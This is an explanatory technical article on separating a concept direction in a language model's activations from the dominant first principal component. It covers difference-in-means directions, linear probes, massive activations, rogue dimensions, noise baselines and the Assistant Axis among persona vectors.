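# Separating a concept direction from the dominant principal component of a language model's activations

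## Concept directions, principal components and four meanings of entanglement

A concept direction is a direction in a language model's activations that researchers propose as representing one concept, such as honesty, fear or refusal. With a good one, an investigator can measure how strongly the concept is present while the model writes, or push the model towards or away from it. But directions for quite different concepts often point largely the same way, along the direction in which the activations vary most. A researcher with a candidate direction for honesty therefore has to find out whether it carries any information about honesty or mostly reflects that dominant direction. This takes some linear algebra and some care with the word "entangled", which has at least four different meanings in the field.

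A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called an activation, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. The term also refers to the average of these vectors over all the tokens of a response.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect evidence for it and counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They argue that researchers can test the hypothesis only for a specific model, layer, feature and data set. One of their cases is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were 62–75%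 accurate when the labels were "black" and "white", and 99% accurate when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone".

Given a unit vector $w$ (a vector of length 1), the score of an activation $x$ is its projection onto $w$:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that most steering methods assume this number reflects how strongly the concept is present. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text.

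### Three directions from four points

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. The concept shifts an activation by (1, 1) when present and (−1, −1) when absent. An unrelated feature, such as formal versus casual style, shifts it by (4, 0) or (−4, 0), and formal text is as common with the concept as without it. The four possible activations are then (5, 1) and (−3, 1) with the concept, and (3, −1) and (−5, −1) without it.

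The simplest recipe for a concept direction is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so $\theta$ = (2, 2), or (0.71, 0.71) after scaling to length 1. This is exactly the direction in which the concept shifts the activations. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove a more general result for pairs of examples, one with the concept and one without. Adding the difference in means to the examples without the concept leaves a smaller average squared distance to their partners than adding any other constant vector.

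The recipe works in the toy case because style is balanced. If we remove (−3, 1) and (3, −1), every remaining example of the concept is formal, and the difference in means becomes (10, 2), which is mostly style. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that factors that co-occur with the concept in a finite data set can contaminate the direction.

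A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict the label from the activation. In its usual form, logistic regression, it outputs a probability

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training picks the $w$ and $b$ that fit the labels best. When a straight line can separate the two classes, training turns $w$ towards the direction with the widest gap between them. For the four points that direction is (0, 1), straight up. The probe classifies all four correctly, and yet it points 45 degrees away from the shift that the concept produces. The difference in means has the opposite problem: with a cut-off at zero it gets two of the four wrong, because style swamps the score. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this trade-off for directions that track whether a statement is true. The probe tilts to cancel interference from the other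 feature, which helps it classify and spoils it as an estimate of the concept's own direction.

Neither recipe yields the direction of greatest variation. For that one needs the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean of $n$ activations,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 17 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

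where the numbers belong to the four points. The variance of the scores along any unit vector $w$ is $w^\top S w$. The first principal component, PC1, is the unit vector $v_1$ that makes this variance as large as possible. It satisfies $S v_1 = \lambda_1 v_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S$ and equals the variance along $v_1$. Its variance share is

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

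with $d$ the number of coordinates. In the example the eigenvalues are 17.06 and 0.94, so PC1 has a share of 95%. It points along (0.998, 0.062), which is almost pure style. The calculation makes no use of the labels. (It doesn't fix a sign either: $-v_1$ serves as well as $v_1$, so only the absolute value of a cosine with PC1 means anything.)

Covariance also connects the difference in means to the probe. For data like the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance within each class. If we add a little vertical noise to the four points so that the inverse exists, the product points almost straight up, like the probe.

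PC1 also differs from the concept direction in real models. Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model at layer 13 on multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The model reached 90% accuracy at picking the target answer when steered with the difference in means, and 62% when steered with PC1 of the activations.

### Which vectors the component comes from

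PC1 is computed from a set of vectors, so "the first principal component of the model" has no meaning unless we specify the set. Suppose one response in the toy example has the tokens (5, 1) and (−3, 1), and another has (3, −1) and (−5, −1). Over the individual tokens, PC1 is almost entirely style. Averaging the tokens in each response leaves two vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their PC1 is the concept direction, and it explains 100% of the variance only because two points always lie on a line. If we instead subtract the vectors in pairs, (5, 1) − (3, −1) and (−3, 1) − (−5, −1) both equal (2, 2), so the differences have no variance and PC1 doesn't exist. Im and Li make this last point about a popular method that takes the top component of paired differences.

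Published work mainly uses three kinds of set. One is the pooled activations of single tokens, where PC1 can hold nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured ten models and found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, mostly at a few token positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1's share fell from 97% to 3% when they left out the first token of each text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it was still 99.7% after the same step. For some models, then, "single-token activations at the middle layer" doesn't describe the set precisely enough.

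The choice of token also matters on small, tidy data sets. Marks and Tegmark fed LLaMA-2 models simple true and false statements. The top two principal components of the activations at the closing punctuation mark separated true statements from false ones. When they used activations at the last word, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, and statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

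Other researchers average activations over a whole response and keep one vector per response. *Many Are My Names* (2026) does this to isolate an effect that lasts throughout generation. Averaging shrinks components specific to a few positions, and averaging over only response tokens removes any component confined to the first token of the prompt. How much other signal averaging removes depends on the architecture. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, which restricts attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, 5% of positions account for 68.4% of the variance across positions, and that averaging erases this signal.

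The remaining kind of set contains concept vectors, each of which summarises many responses. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and averaged the activations over the responses for each role. A role could yield one vector for full and one for partial role-play, so 377 to 463 vectors per model remained after filtering. PC1 of these vectors runs from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. It is close to what they call the Assistant Axis, the direction from role-played characters towards the default assistant. Between 4 and 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variance among the role vectors, but the same components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance across 18,777 ordinary chat responses. A direction can therefore dominate a set of personas but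 account for only a modest share of the variance in everyday responses.

A reported overlap with PC1 therefore needs to specify the set used to compute PC1, along with the model, layer and tokens. Two papers may both report a cosine of 0.7 with PC1 when their PC1s are unrelated directions.

### Four questions behind the word "entangled"

One meaning of entanglement is geometric. A concept direction is entangled with PC1 to the extent that the angle between them is small. If $u$ and $w$ are unit vectors along the two directions, the cosine of the angle is $u \cdot w$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the four-point example, the difference in means and PC1 have a cosine of 0.75.

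A statistical version asks whether the two scores rise and fall together over a body of text. Their correlation is

$$\operatorname{corr}(u, w) = \frac{u^\top S w}{\sqrt{(u^\top S u)\,(w^\top S w)}}$$

and because $S$ appears in it, the answer changes with the text even if the directions stay put. For the same pair of directions the correlation is 0.98, much higher than the cosine suggests. PC1 has so much variance that any direction with a fair overlap mostly inherits its scores. It can go further than that. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) stand at a right angle, and their scores over the four points still correlate at 0.89. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) includes a formal lemma to this effect for spaces of three or more dimensions: orthogonality of two vectors gives no information about whether their scores are statistically dependent.

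A correlation of 0.98 looks like grounds for throwing the candidate away. That would be a mistake in the toy case. With the PC1 score alone, the best single cut-off classifies three of the four points correctly. With both scores a linear classifier gets all four, because the small part of the candidate that PC1 misses is the part that separates the classes. This is the predictive question, whether one direction adds information about the concept beyond what the other already supplies. (Four points prove nothing about a real model, of course; they only show that the two answers can come apart.)

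Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) turn the predictive question into four measurements in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They train classifiers on the subspace that a method assigns to a concept, which may be a single direction, and on what remains of the space after that subspace is removed. Retention is the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy for it outside. Purity is the error rate for some other concept inside the subspace, and interference is the error rate for that other concept outside. High purity is therefore desirable, while high interference means that the removal damaged information about the other concept.

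Entanglement need not be symmetric. In BERT, an older text model, Naowarat and colleagues could predict little about a person's profession from the one-dimensional gender subspace, but they could predict gender to some extent from the subspace for 28 professions. They also compared two estimation methods and found different subspaces that predicted the concept equally well, so an honesty direction may not be unique. In a speech model, earlier studies had reported that the subspaces for speaker identity and speech sounds were nearly orthogonal, but Naowarat and colleagues used the same estimation method and could still read information about the sounds from the speaker subspace.

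The causal question is whether changing one direction alters the model's behaviour in a way that changing the other does not. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) use "entanglement" in this causal sense, to mean that a local intervention has unintended effects downstream. Such effects can occur even when the directions are orthogonal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examined orthogonal directions that both control refusal and found that ablating one (removing the activations' component along it) could change how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

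Variance is also a poor predictor of causal effect. At the final layer of GPT-2 small, two directions account for 90% of the variance. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) shifted the activations along the eight directions of highest variance. This changed the next-token predictions by an average of 0.12 nats (a unit of distance between probability distributions), compared with 0.56 nats for shifts of the same length in random directions.

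Two directions meant to capture the same concept can predict it about equally well but differ in how much they change the model's output. Marks and Tegmark derived two truth directions from statements about cities, one with logistic regression and one with the difference in means, and both classified a separate set of statements about Spanish vocabulary about equally well. They then added each direction to the activations of false vocabulary statements and checked whether the model labelled them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model is as confident as it is for a true statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference in means scored 0.77. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the size of the gap depends on the model.

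## What the first component is made of, and what its share of variance shows

At the middle layer of GPT-2, PC1 accounts for 96.66% of the variance of single-token activations. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text and recomputed PC1, its share fell to 3.89%. The original PC1 was therefore little more than the difference between first tokens and all the others. If a candidate honesty direction overlaps with it, the overlap most likely comes from how the researcher handled first tokens, which has nothing to do with honesty. Researchers should find out what PC1 consists of before comparing anything with it.

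### Recomputing PC1 without the outliers

The check takes a few lines of code. The investigator subtracts the mean activation and computes PC1 over all tokens, then recomputes the mean and PC1 without the first token of each text, and again without special tokens (markers the tokenizer adds, for example at the start of a text). Delisle and Tan did this with about 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per model, in passages of up to 128 tokens. The table gives PC1's share of the variance, in percent.

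| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.24 | 91.25 | 91.25 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65 | 91.60 | 91.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87 | 99.68 | 99.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.52 | 66.73 | 14.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker added | 8.79 | 8.69 | 8.72 |

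In Pythia and Qwen, later tokens must also contribute to the dominant component. Llama, with its weights unchanged, behaves like them when the tokenizer doesn't add its start marker. Gemma's share drops only in the last column, possibly because of padding. Delisle and Tan dropped position zero of the array, but if a tokenizer pads short texts on the left, the start marker comes later, so dropping position zero would miss it. In their runs with longer passages, dropping position zero left Gemma's share at exactly 70.79%, which is consistent with this explanation.

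An activation's length identifies outliers better than its position does. In Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.8% of the activations at layer 7 were more than five times as long as the median. Removing them reduced PC1's share of variance from 99.7% to 2.9%, and cut-offs of ten or twenty times the median gave the same result. At layer 30, the choice of cut-off mattered more. Cut-offs of five or ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but a cut-off of twenty times left in almost every outlier, and the share stayed at 75%.

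How can 0.8% of the tokens produce nearly all the variance? Suppose a fraction $f$ of the tokens sits at a distance $D$ from the rest, always in the same direction, and let $W$ be the remaining variance summed over all coordinates. After centring, the two groups contribute a variance of $f(1-f)D^2$ along the line between them, so PC1's share is roughly

$$w \approx \frac{f(1-f)D^2}{f(1-f)D^2 + W}$$

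With $f = 0.008$, a share of 99.7% requires $D$ to be about 200 times $\sqrt{W}$, the typical distance of an ordinary token from the average. Real models do have gaps this large. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove the gap, because it shifts both groups by the same amount.

Two sums then show which tokens and coordinates drive the component. If $s_i = v_1 \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})$ is the centred score of token $i$ on PC1, then

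$$\lambda_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{d} v_{1j}^2 = 1$$

The share of PC1's variance that comes from token $i$ is $s_i^2/(n\lambda_1)$, and the weight of coordinate $j$ in the direction is $v_{1j}^2$. The twenty largest values of each are worth printing. If a handful of tokens supply most of the variance and two or three coordinates have most of the weight, PC1 very probably comes from massive activations.

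### Massive activations

The term "massive activations" comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a number in an activation vector massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four such numbers among roughly 40,000. The largest was about 2,600, and the median magnitude was 0.2. These numbers all lay in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

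The coordinates are fixed for each model, but the affected tokens differ between models. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, Sun and colleagues found massive values only on the first token, which agrees with the collapse of GPT-2's PC1 in the table. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, the massive values also appeared on punctuation and words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". A rule for excluding tokens that works for one model can therefore easily fail for another.

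The large values usually appear suddenly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them in Qwen3-4B to one layer. Before that layer, the first token's activation vector is about as long as any other token's. In that layer, unusually large and aligned parameters in the normalisation and feed-forward steps amplify it. Each later layer adds its output to what it receives, so the large values persist. In LLaMA2-7B, they last from layer 2 to layer 30.

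For this reason, PC1's share depends heavily on the layer. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured 5% at the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. The share stayed near that level until layer 7, fell to 45% after layer 10, rose to 64% after layer 11, and was 6% after the final normalisation. Someone who measured only one middle layer would conclude that the model is almost one-dimensional. Measuring three or four layers, including one before the jump, is enough to correct this mistake.

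Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove how large the top component must be when one token is very long. Their result concerns uncentred activations, so the relevant quantity is the share of total squared length. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token, $R$ the summed squared lengths of the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between the first token and token $i$. Projecting everything onto the direction of the first token captures all of $M$, plus a part of $R$:

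$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

No single direction can capture more than $\sigma_1^2$, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least as large as what the first token's direction captures. Dividing that amount by $M + R$ gives the lower bound on the share. If the first token is 100 times as long as each of 127 others, the share is at least 10,000/10,127, or 98.7%, even if the others are all perpendicular to it. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the bound almost equalled the measured value, so the other tokens added very little.

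They also tested the explanation by deleting what the first feed-forward step writes to the start marker in LLaMA3 8B. The length of the marker's activation vector then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and the concentration in one direction largely disappeared.

The model still depends on PC1. Sun and colleagues set the massive values of LLaMA2-7B, at most four numbers, to zero, and its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set each value to its average over many texts, accuracy didn't change. The model therefore depends on these values being present, but doesn't use them to store information about the particular text. One function of the values is to attract attention. An attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens, and when it has nothing useful to add, it can put that weight on a token that contributes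 almost nothing.

Delisle and Tan found the same thing for PC1 as a whole. When they replaced every token's PC1 score in Llama-3.1-8B with the overall average, the prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats. When they used the average for each token's position in the text instead, the loss was 2.60 again. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and to 4.44 with the position averages. The remaining increase is what one would expect if Qwen's outliers don't occur at fixed positions, though other explanations are possible.

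Researchers disagree about whether to call this an artefact. Sun and colleagues trained models whose attention had extra, explicit bias vectors, and massive activations didn't form. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with one stream that layers can overwrite and another that they can only add to. In these models, at 160 and 290 million parameters, the outlier still formed on the start token, inside the add-only stream. I think these two results show that the function is hard to train away, but that a model will use an easier mechanism if it has one. When testing a concept direction, it is reasonable to call the variance an artefact, though the word describes the mechanism poorly.

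### Rogue dimensions, 2021

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied anisotropy, the tendency of activations for unrelated tokens to point in similar directions. They measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a text model older than today's chat models, one coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of that average. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions.

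A coordinate can raise the average similarity just by having a large constant value, but the rogue dimensions also drive the differences between pairs. After one coordinate was removed from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones, so which tokens looked alike had depended almost entirely on that coordinate. Standardising every coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning.

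Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones that mattered most for the predictions. In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, the massive activations strongly affected the predictions. A coordinate's dominance in a similarity measure is therefore not evidence for or against its causal importance.

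Rogue dimensions and massive activations also need different checks. Massive activations occur on very few tokens. Other coordinates are large on many tokens, and Sun and colleagues found 10 of these "outlier features" in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were the coordinates of the massive activations. Leaving out the first token doesn't remove the effect of a coordinate that is large everywhere, so the investigator should also check the coordinates.

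Early explanations attributed anisotropy to rare words, which training pushes away in a common direction. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) also found it in models that read characters or bytes, and in most of the speech and vision models they tried, so rare words can't be the whole cause. They propose attention as a cause, since a shared drift makes it easier for a head to concentrate on a few tokens. A shared drift is a property of the mean, whereas PC1 measures variation around the mean, but the two directions can nearly coincide. In Pythia-1.4B, the absolute cosine between PC1 and the mean activation is 0.95, presumably because the same outliers strongly affect both.

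### How 99.96% explained can leave a third unexplained

Delisle and Tan mainly study sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers judge such a dictionary partly by how much of the activations' variance it explains. In Qwen-2.5-7B, theirs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

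Both figures are correct. Write $w$ for PC1's share and $F$ for a fraction of variance unexplained. The error along PC1 and the error perpendicular to it add up, like the squared sides of a right triangle, so

$$F_{\text{total}} = w\,F_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,F_{\text{rest}}$$

If the reconstruction gets PC1 almost exactly right, the first term vanishes and

$$F_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{F_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

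They call $1/(1-w)$ the dominance factor. Imagine 10,000 units of variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 9,988.8 of them lie along PC1 and 11.2 lie elsewhere. The dictionary misses 3.7 units in total. As a part of 10,000 that's 0.04%, and as a part of 11.2 it's 33%. The factor is about 890 here, 32 in GPT-2 and 3.3 in Gemma-2-9B, and in all the models they measured the approximation was within 0.2% of the true ratio. (A "reconstruction" that keeps PC1 and replaces everything else with the average would already explain 99.89% of the variance in Qwen.)

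The formula applies to any reconstruction that reproduces PC1 accurately. For example, if PC1 alone explains 94% of the variance, and a reconstruction from a few persona or concept directions explains 95%, the reconstruction captures only one sixth of the variance outside PC1.

A dominant component can also distort the search for directions. Let $v$ be a unit vector along PC1 and $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it. The two dictionary directions $\cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u$ and $\cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$ add up to a multiple of $v$ for any $u$ and $\theta$, so a trained dictionary can reconstruct PC1 from infinitely many pairs. If an experimenter deletes one direction in a pair, the other's component along $u$ is no longer cancelled and disrupts the model, which makes the deleted direction look important even though it is only a fragment of PC1.

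Delisle and Tan trained each dictionary several times from different random starting points. They ranked the features of GPT-2's dictionary by how much deleting each one hurt the model's predictions. Only 5.5% of the top 50 recurred in another run, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. Subtracting PC1 before training and adding it back afterwards raised the top 50's recurrence rate to 73%. This correction also made the features more useful. In Pythia-1.4B, editing five top-ranked features never switched the model between "is" and "are" to match an edited subject before the correction, but did so 37.5% of the time after it. Gemma-2-2B, with a PC1 share of 78%, had little to correct, and its success rate was around 64% with or without the correction.

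### Variance is not information

Consider activations in 4,096 dimensions with independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. A concept is present in half of the examples, and its presence moves the activation by 4 along one direction. Each class then lies 2 standard deviations from the midpoint. With a cut-off there, a classifier that knows the direction is right with probability

$$\Phi(2) = 97.7\%$$

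where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The class averages sit at +2 and −2, so the concept adds a variance of 4. The noise adds 4,096. The concept's share is 4/4,100, or about 0.1%.

If we add an unrelated feature with a variance of 100,000 in another direction, PC1 becomes that feature's direction and accounts for 96% of the variance. The concept's share drops to 0.004%, because it depends on everything else that varies in the data. The classifier is still right 97.7% of the time, because its accuracy depends on the gap between the classes relative to the noise along the concept's direction, and neither has changed.

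Results from real models are similar. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers on averaged activations from eight models, for four tasks involving sentiment, emotion and news topics. Accuracy with the full activation ranged from 79% to 86%, and removing PC1 changed it by at most 0.2 percentage points in any model. With PC1 alone, accuracy was 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for uniform guessing. So PC1 held most of the variance but almost none of the information about these labels. However, these tasks are easy and have many redundant cues, and the result would differ for a concept that PC1 does track, so investigators have to run the comparison for the concept they are studying.

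PC1 does carry some information. In Pythia-1.4B, the absolute correlation between its score and the length of the activation vector is above 0.999, and the score predicts about a fifth of the variance in log token position. It predicts essentially nothing about how common the token is, which the full activation predicts very well.

### What a 50% or 70% cut-off depends on

Researchers often summarise a set of vectors by the number of components needed to reach 50% or 70% of the variance, as Lu and colleagues did for their role vectors. Some researchers also use a 50% cut-off on neutral text to decide how many components to remove from a concept direction. The number of components needed depends on the model, but also on several choices that have little to do with it.

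The number of vectors affects the shares of variance most when it is small. After centring, $n$ vectors span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so PC1's share can't be less than $1/(n-1)$. With three vectors, it is always at least 50%. With ten vectors of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, seven components are enough to explain 70% of the variance, but with 400 such vectors it takes more than 200. Reaching 70% with seven components would therefore be strong evidence of structure in a set of 400 vectors, but in a set of ten, noise alone could explain it.

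Centring the activations can by itself change what dominates the first component. Timkey and van Schijndel found a coordinate in XLNet's final layer with an average value of 180, while the other 767 had an average near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of that coordinate's average is 32,400, and the other coordinates' variances sum to about 455. Without centring, the coordinate would therefore account for over 98% of the squared length even if it had the same value for every token. Centring would reduce such a constant coordinate's contribution to zero.

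Scaling has a similar effect. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation stops any one coordinate from dominating, and dividing each vector by its length stops any one token from doing so. For one published GPT-2 dictionary, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error in the raw space and 1.03 times in the space where every activation has the same length. A few long vectors can also dominate when concept vectors are averaged. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, a few pairs of examples for a concept about the Golden Gate gave differences about ten times as long as the rest. Scaling all differences to length 1 before averaging improved steering for this concept and for 11 of the 19 others tested. It gave no such benefit in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where the lengths vary less. Scaling may also remove information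 carried by a vector's length.

The choice of text can change PC1's share of the variance just as much. Delisle and Tan evaluated one Pythia-160M layer on passages of different lengths, with all tokens included. PC1 held 88% of the variance with 128-token passages, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049. First tokens are the outliers, and they make up a smaller fraction of longer passages, so they contribute less to the variance. A rule that keeps enough components to explain 70% of the variance would keep one for the 128-token passages and several for the 2,049-token passages.

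Two studies of nearly the same model report very different results, probably because Delisle and Tan's figure includes the start marker and the one in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) doesn't. Delisle and Tan found that one component held 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* lists Llama-3-8B among the models without large values in the middle layers, where hundreds of components are needed for most of the variance. The largest value it reports for that model is 30 to 40, in the final layers.

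### Noise baselines

A share also needs a baseline, because noise has a first principal component too. For $n$ vectors of independent noise with variance 1 in $d$ dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the distribution of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix when both numbers are large. The largest is close to $(1 + \sqrt{d/n})^2$, and the eigenvalues sum to about $d$, so

$$\text{share of PC1} \approx \frac{(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2}{d}$$

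For 400 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with the same true variance in every direction, PC1's share of the sample variance is $(1 + 3.2)^2/4{,}096$, or 0.43%. Each direction's true share is 0.024%. PC1's share is almost 18 times as large because PC1 is the direction in which the sample happens to vary most.

This baseline can hide a concept as well as expose one. Suppose the 400 vectors come from the two classes 4 standard deviations apart. Random-matrix theory puts the largest eigenvalue at about 17.8 in that case, against 17.6 for noise alone, and the share is 0.43% either way. Nobody looking at the variance would notice the concept. Yet the difference in means computed from the 400 labelled vectors would classify new examples with about 86% accuracy. (It falls short of 97.7% because 400 examples don't determine the direction exactly.)

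For real activations, 0.43% is far too low a baseline, because real coordinates differ in scale and vary together even when the network has learned nothing. Delisle and Tan ran about 66,000 tokens through randomly initialised copies of Pythia-160M, and PC1 accounted for between 3.7% and 5.0% of the variance, depending on the layer. That is more than twenty times the theoretical baseline of 0.16% for independent noise of the same size.

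Parallel analysis, a method from psychometrics, builds the baseline from the data instead. The investigator

1. arranges the vectors as rows of a table and shuffles each column separately, so that every coordinate keeps its own values but loses its connection to the others;
2. computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled table;
3. repeats this a few hundred times;
4. keeps PC1 only if its real eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones, and does the same for PC2 and so on.

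Comparing PC1 with the PC1 of a column-shuffled table accounts for unequal scales. If a single coordinate has 90% of the variance, PC1 of the shuffled table will also have about 90%, so the real PC1 won't stand out. Standardising the coordinates first would stop that coordinate from masking patterns among the rest. But shuffling columns also destroys the correlations that every network has, so passing the test shows that the coordinates vary together but isn't evidence that the concepts under study are the reason.

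For a set of concept vectors, the better baseline comes from shuffling labels. Suppose each vector is the average of $m$ responses for one role or emotion. The investigator leaves the activations alone, deals the responses out to the roles at random, averages again and recomputes PC1. If $S$ is the covariance of single responses, these random averages have a covariance of about

$$\frac{S}{m}$$

which has the same eigenvectors and the same shares as $S$. If 60% of the variance among responses lies along a style direction, then 60% of the variance among meaningless "role vectors" will lie along it as well. A paper that reports a 60% share for its real role vectors has so far reported nothing about roles.

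The amount of variance along PC1 is better evidence than its share of whether roles differ along it. Averages of 50 randomly chosen responses have only a fiftieth of the variance of single responses. If the real role vectors vary much more than that along PC1, the roles differ along it, even if PC1's share of variance is the same for both sets of averages. So the investigator should compare the eigenvalues with those from shuffled labels, and report the shares too. Responses to the same question, or from the same conversation, have to be shuffled as a group, because otherwise the baseline is too low.

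### What follows from a high share

If PC1 has a high share, measures that weight directions by variance, including reconstruction scores, distances and scores on other directions, will mostly reflect PC1 in that set. On average, PC1 contributes a fraction $w$ of the variance of scores on random directions. When Delisle and Tan tried to predict token position in Pythia-6.9B, PC1 explained 20.8% of the variance in position. The 95th percentile was 20.9% for random directions, but 2.2% for random directions perpendicular to PC1. A researcher who tested one of the unrestricted random directions might have mistaken it for a position direction when the result came from its overlap with PC1.

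Even if PC1 holds 97% of the variance, it may not represent a concept, a candidate direction that overlaps with it may still be meaningful, and the remaining variance may not be noise. If that share falls sharply when a few tokens are left out, it is sensible to exclude them, or at least to report the share with and without them, and then measure the candidate's overlap with the recomputed PC1.

PC1 sometimes still has a large share of the variance when the activations are averaged over response tokens, which don't include the start marker. If PC1 has far more variance than shuffled labels produce, something about the responses themselves must vary along it. It then makes sense to read the responses at its two ends to find out what it tracks.

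## The Assistant Axis and other dominant axes among persona vectors

Persona vectors suit this kind of interpretation because each one averages many responses and has a name. Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant was at the same end of PC1 as the consultant personas, far from the ghosts and bards, and inferred that PC1 roughly measures how similar a persona is to the assistant. How well this inference holds depends on how they built the vectors.

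### From 330,000 responses to a few hundred vectors

Lu and colleagues drew up their 275 roles, from lawyer and debugger to hive and leviathan, with help from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. Each role has five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that tell the model to act the part. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question under every prompt, which produced 330,000 responses per model, 1,200 for each role.

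A judge model then labeled the responses. "Fully role-playing" meant the model took on the role and didn't mention being an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" meant it still called itself an AI but showed some attributes of the role. Lu and colleagues dropped all other responses, grouped the rest by role and label, and kept groups with at least ten responses. They averaged each group's middle-layer activations over all response tokens to get a role vector. They then subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one and computed the principal components.

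If every role answers the same 240 questions, the effects of topic mostly cancel when one role vector is compared with another. The filter makes this cancellation less reliable, since a role with ten surviving responses covers at most ten questions. An average over ten responses also has 120 times the sampling variance of an average over 1,200, so some of the variation among role vectors probably comes from sampling noise in roles with few responses.

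Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 character traits instead of roles. The table gives the number of vectors in each set and the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% | Trait vectors | Components for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 239 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 240 | 4 |
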